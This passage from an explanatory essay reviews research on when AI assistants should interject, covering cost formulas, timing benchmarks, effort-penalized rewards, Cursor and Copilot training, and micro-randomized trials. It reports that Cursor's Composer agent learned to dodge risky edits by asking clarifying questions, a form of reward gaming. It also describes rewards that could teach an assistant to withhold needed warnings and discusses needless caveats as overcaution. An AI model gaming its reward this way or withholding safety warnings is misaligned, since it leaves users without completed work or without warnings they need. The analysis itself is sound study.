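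The formula could also discourage a warning the user needs. Suppose the assistant adds a 60-token warning about the database to the programmer's two-line fix. The cost rises by 30. If the judge's criteria cover only the crash, quality stays the same, so the warning lowers the score even if she needed it. The formula also doesn't count time she spends outside the chat, such as six minutes setting up a log the assistant suggested.

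Imai and colleagues say the measure of quality has to reflect the task's purpose. For a student, for example, quality should mean learning, because otherwise an assistant that gives away the answer would score best. By the same reasoning, a programmer's score should include security, but whoever designs the test has to think of that beforehand.

### Testing when an assistant speaks

A session score doesn't show which interjection caused the harm. To identify it, researchers build benchmarks from recorded activity and check whether an assistant speaks at the right moments.

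Tao An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* surveys this research for assistants that are always on, such as those in smart glasses. It describes two groups of researchers who rarely cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, one group worked out the cost of interruptions in detail but had no assistant that could help much. Since 2024, the other group has had capable assistants but has included only parts of the cost, such as a penalty for false alarms.

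The survey identifies evaluation as the main obstacle. Mobile health researchers can check a prompt against a *proximal outcome*, a short-term result validated as a sign of the benefit they want. For an exercise app, this might be how much a person walks in the next half hour. General assistants have no such shared, validated outcome, so developers have no agreed reward to train them on.

To help fill this gap, An proposes a benchmark with an explicit cost for interrupting. In a trial on 131.5 hours of artificially seeded labels, its measures distinguished between several reference policies. This check is necessary, but showing that users would be better off with the highest-scoring policy would require the validated outcome that is missing.

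Other benchmarks improve parts of the measurement:

- **Partial credit for timing.** Many tests accept any message within a fixed number of seconds of a reference time. *FLUID* (2026) instead uses a window that opens at the first sign of need, or when the user stops speaking, and closes when the help is no longer useful. The score varies within the window. It averages only over messages the user needed, so a developer has to count false alarms separately.
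- **The same message at different times.** *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) keeps an assistant's contribution to a group chat fixed and compares its timing with the participants' own judgments. This separates timing from content, which the JetBrains study of coding suggestions could not do. But it measures when people want a message, which may not be when it helps them most.
- **A price for each question.** *Ask When It Pays* (2026) tests agents that search for a particular object and can ask for directions. A failed search scores zero, and a successful one scores *e*<sup>−*wn*</sup>, where *n* is the number of questions and *w* is their price. (The full formula has different prices for four types of question.)

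Suppose *w* is 0.2 and an agent that asks nothing succeeds 60 percent of the time, for an average score of 0.60. If one question raises its success rate to 80 percent, its score rises to 0.8 × *e*<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 0.65. If it needs two questions to reach 80 percent, its score is 0.54, lower than if it had asked nothing. Asking therefore helps only when the higher success rate outweighs the penalty for the questions. The formula treats all failures alike, so an agent that gives up scores the same as one that breaks something.

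In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus, Horvitz and colleagues (2026) measured benefit and harm separately. They used recordings of people in mixed-reality headsets doing physical tasks, such as making a pin badge with a press. An assistant had given these people one instruction at a time and waited for them to ask for the next. The researchers tested whether AI models could tell when each of 1,179 steps was complete, so that the assistant could continue without being asked.

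If a person finishes a step ten seconds before asking for the next and the model detects this after 1.5 seconds, it saves 85 percent of the wait. If the model moves on when the person hasn't completed the step correctly, that counts as a false positive.

| How the assistant decides to move on | Possible time saved | Steps with a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| After the time an expert took | 35.8% | 39.6% |
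| Ten seconds after that | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 checks an image every second | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro watches video | 45.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses when to check again | 31.9% | 11.0% |

The video version was the most accurate on individual checks, at 82.6 percent, but it moved on wrongly in almost half of the steps. A single wrong "yes" can interrupt someone, and frequent checks create many chances for one. If a model gives a wrong "yes" in 3 percent of its checks, it has a 46 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent checks. A developer who looked only at accuracy per check would choose the video version, even though people might find it unbearable to use.

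Even the best-balanced version would make about one false start in every nine steps. Andrist and colleagues did not test it on live users because they expected frustration at such errors to outweigh any effect of timing. The models are now out of date, so newer ones may make fewer errors. The measure of time saved also assumes that people wanted to move on as soon as they finished, though some may have used the pause to check their work.

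An assistant that continuously checks whether to interject also needs a way to decide that takes little computation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a small model on records of which files, programs and web pages a person used, and in what order. Given one moment when the person needed a suggestion and one when they did not, the model ranked the first higher about 74 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best language model tested and 50 percent for guessing. It took 11 milliseconds per decision, while the language models took at least 40.

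The small model was worse at recognizing moments when any suggestion would be unwelcome, where the corresponding figure was 64 percent. The models it was compared with were also small versions of Qwen3, an open model, so the result doesn't show that it would beat the best language models.

Better timing explains only a small part of the improvement in suggestions. Adding the small model's decisions to 14 assistants raised their scores by an average of 16.7 points on a 100-point scale that combines missed needs and false alarms. But the score fell by only 3.2 points when Liu and colleagues made the assistants speak at every opportunity and left the rest of the system unchanged. Telling the assistants which files and pages were relevant had a larger effect. A reward model judged the suggestions, so the score may share the weaknesses of preference data.

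Training an assistant on a benchmark built from labeled moments can also teach it to withhold warnings, because annotators can label only the needs they notice. If they overlook the hole in the programmer's database code, a warning about it will count as a false alarm.

### Subtracting effort from the reward

Developers can also put the user's effort directly into training. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a small assistant with the reward

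reward = task score − 0.01 × effort

effort = 0.5 × turns + 0.1 × user's tokens + 0.4 × assistant's tokens

Each part of the effort is expressed as a share of a maximum, so both effort and task score run from 0 to 1. The penalty for even the most laborious conversation therefore equals only one percentage point of task score. Another language model played the user.

| | With the effort penalty | Without it |
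|---|---|---|
| Math problems solved | 79.6% | 82.2% |
| Code tests passed | 51.1% | 54.4% |
| Match between document and target (0 to 100) | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| Assistant's tokens per math conversation | 541 | 871 |
| Assistant's tokens per coding conversation | 460 | 527 |
| Assistant's tokens per writing conversation | 960 | 1,396 |

The penalty made the conversations shorter, and the differences in task score are small enough to be chance. It may seem surprising that such a small penalty had so much effect, but the training method can magnify it. The assistant attempts each task several times, and training reinforces each attempt according to

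(its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If every attempt solves the problem, the attempts differ only in effort, so the standard deviation is tiny. Dividing by it makes a slight difference in length count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer on another problem.

A penalty on effort could therefore teach an assistant to withhold a warning. Suppose a developer trains the programmer's assistant this way, with a task score that records only whether the crash stops. Every attempt stops the crash, but half also mention the hole in the database code. Those attempts are longer, so they receive a below-average reward, and the assistant becomes less likely to give the warning. A smaller penalty wouldn't reliably prevent this, because the division can restore the penalty's influence.

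Zeng and colleagues also tried to save users effort without relying on the penalty. Their assistant drafts a reply, predicts the user's response, and revises the draft before showing it if it expects a complaint. Under the same reward, training the assistant to make these predictions reduced the user's replies by 8 percent in coding and 17 percent in writing, while task scores rose. But a programmer who doesn't know about the hole wouldn't complain about a missing warning, so predicting her response wouldn't teach the assistant to include one.

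Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, charge for questions according to how hard they are to answer. Their agent loses 0.1 points for a question the simulated user can't answer and 0.5 for one that would require research, such as inspecting the code. It gains 0.05 points if all of its questions are easy. A preliminary experiment compared three settings:

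| Training reward | Questions | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
| Penalty | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The penalty raised the share of questions that were good from 51 to 90 percent, but it also eliminated 70 percent of the good questions. The bonus brought back some of them without adding bad ones, so rewarding useful interjections can partly offset the tendency toward silence.

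The agent may not have needed all the good questions it stopped asking. In the main experiment, agents were given a vague request and had to find which parts of a program to change. The agent trained with all the rewards did about as well as one trained on the task alone (56.3 and 56.8 points out of 100), and many more of its sessions demanded little of the user (76 percent compared with 42).

These savings did not fully carry over to real people. In a study with 33 participants who could program, the trained agent asked questions in 98 percent of sessions, and participants judged the number about right 79 percent of the time. They rated it higher overall than the untrained version (3.75 compared with 3.45), although the two solved almost the same share of problems. But the trained agent asked more questions that took a lot of effort to answer, and some participants complained of generic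 or repeated questions. Evidently, the simulated users did not accurately reflect what real people find tiring.

Sun and colleagues rate a session as demanding a lot of effort if the agent answers a vague request wrongly without having asked anything, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. A developer could penalize missing warnings in a similar way, by planting known hazards in test tasks and lowering the assistant's score whenever the simulated user runs into one without being warned.

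### Learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Simulated users have no shop to run, but developers of popular tools can learn from people doing their own work. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company behind the code editor Cursor trains its Tab feature, which suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, Tab earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

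0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Tab should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. This is Horvitz's threshold with a loss of 0.25 and a benefit of 0.75, but Tab learns when to make suggestions from users' reactions instead of applying a separate rule.

The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. If they had previously accepted 20 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, still accept about 20, and reject 59 instead of 80. This is good evidence that training can reduce unwanted suggestions without reducing the number users accept, though it doesn't show whether users finished their work sooner.

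Acceptance can be a misleading target, however. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally trained its coding assistant, Copilot, to maximize its acceptance rate, which can favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of an accepted suggestion stays in the code, and a new model increased that amount by 20 percent. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

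A reward of this kind would work badly for warnings. An assistant with a 25 percent threshold would withhold a warning that has a 2 percent chance of saving the programmer's customer records. A warning also gives her nothing to accept, and if she dismisses it because she is in a hurry, the reward would count the warning as unnecessary. Developers should therefore train and evaluate warnings separately from code completions.

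Cursor also encountered the opposite problem. Part of the reward for Composer, its coding agent, depended on the edits it made. Cursor reports that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. If the company had not noticed and changed the reward, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply and the agent would have interrupted people more. Training needs to penalize questions too, or an agent can use them to avoid the task without losing points.

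None of these rewards measures how the work turned out. A developer could ask people to compare replies after using them for their own tasks, when the programmer knows whether the shop works and how long the fix took. But once she has fixed the crash with one reply, she can't start fresh with another, so the developer would have to assign replies at random across many people or occasions and compare the results.

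### Withholding interjections at random

Mobile health researchers already measure the effects of prompts with *micro-randomized trials*. An app randomly sends or withholds a prompt at each of many moments, and researchers compare what people do next in the two cases.

Suppose an assistant flips a virtual coin whenever it has a suggestion that might help a programmer with her debugging. The coin decides whether it makes the suggestion, and it then records how long she takes to reach her next successful test. If she averages 31 minutes with a suggestion and 30 without, the suggestions delay her by a minute on average, even after counting the time saved by the useful ones. Nobody has to estimate how long she spent refocusing, and coffee breaks she would have taken anyway affect both averages about equally.

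A one-minute difference is hard to detect. If the times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a developer needs about 6,300 moments with a suggestion and 6,300 without for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A five-minute difference would take only about 250 of each. A company with a million users could measure either in a day, but an assistant could hardly learn such small effects for one person.

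The experiment also has to avoid overwhelming people with prompts. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) examines a trial of an app that prompts people to move when they have been sitting. The app had to average 1.5 prompts a day and spread them evenly over the possible times. If someone is eligible for a prompt five times in a day, a 30 percent chance each time gives the right average, but if she is eligible ten times, it gives an average of three. The number of eligible times isn't known in the morning, so the app has to adjust the chance as the day goes on. An assistant with a limit on interruptions would have the same problem.

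Randomizing individual moments can miss harm that builds up. If needless warnings lead the programmer to skip all warnings, she will skip them throughout the experiment, and comparing moments won't reveal the cause. To measure this habituation, a developer would have to assign some users to get more warnings than others for several weeks.

The result also depends on which outcome the experiment measures. If it measures only the time to the next successful test, a security warning will look like a pure delay. The developer would conclude that the assistant should stop giving it, and the large sample would make that conclusion seem well founded. A longer follow-up might include the damage from an attack, but attacks are too rare for most experiments to detect.

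Withholding a warning at random is also wrong if the assistant has good reason to expect severe harm. Developers can study such warnings in a practice environment instead, as Anthropic did when it showed testers a dangerous command. They can withhold ordinary tips, offers of more help and progress reports at random, because many are probably worthless and a user loses little by missing one.

### Writing the rule down

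Developers also describe the behavior they want in documents used to train and evaluate their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes needless caveats as a failure of excessive caution. It also says that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and encourages Claude to find ways to ask questions while it keeps working. But it says a pause is especially likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the cost of asking the user.

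These instructions are consistent with much of the research on interruptions. Unlike a penalty on length, a written rule can also treat a reminder to consult a professional differently from a warning about a command that deletes data. Users can also read the rule and object to it.

However, a word such as "needless" leaves the hardest judgment to the model, or to whoever grades its replies. A grader who sees only the programmer's question and the reply may not know whether her shop is a test copy or holds real customers' addresses. If graders mark down every caveat that looks like boilerplate, the model may learn to avoid caveats altogether.

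Developers can test whether an assistant warns only when necessary by using pairs of cases that differ in one fact. For example, a programmer's code might run on a private test copy in one case and handle live orders in the other. An assistant that warns her in both cases adds a needless caveat in the first, and one that warns her in neither leaves out a warning she needs in the second. A count of caveats would favor the assistant that never warns, so the test has to report missed warnings separately from needless ones.
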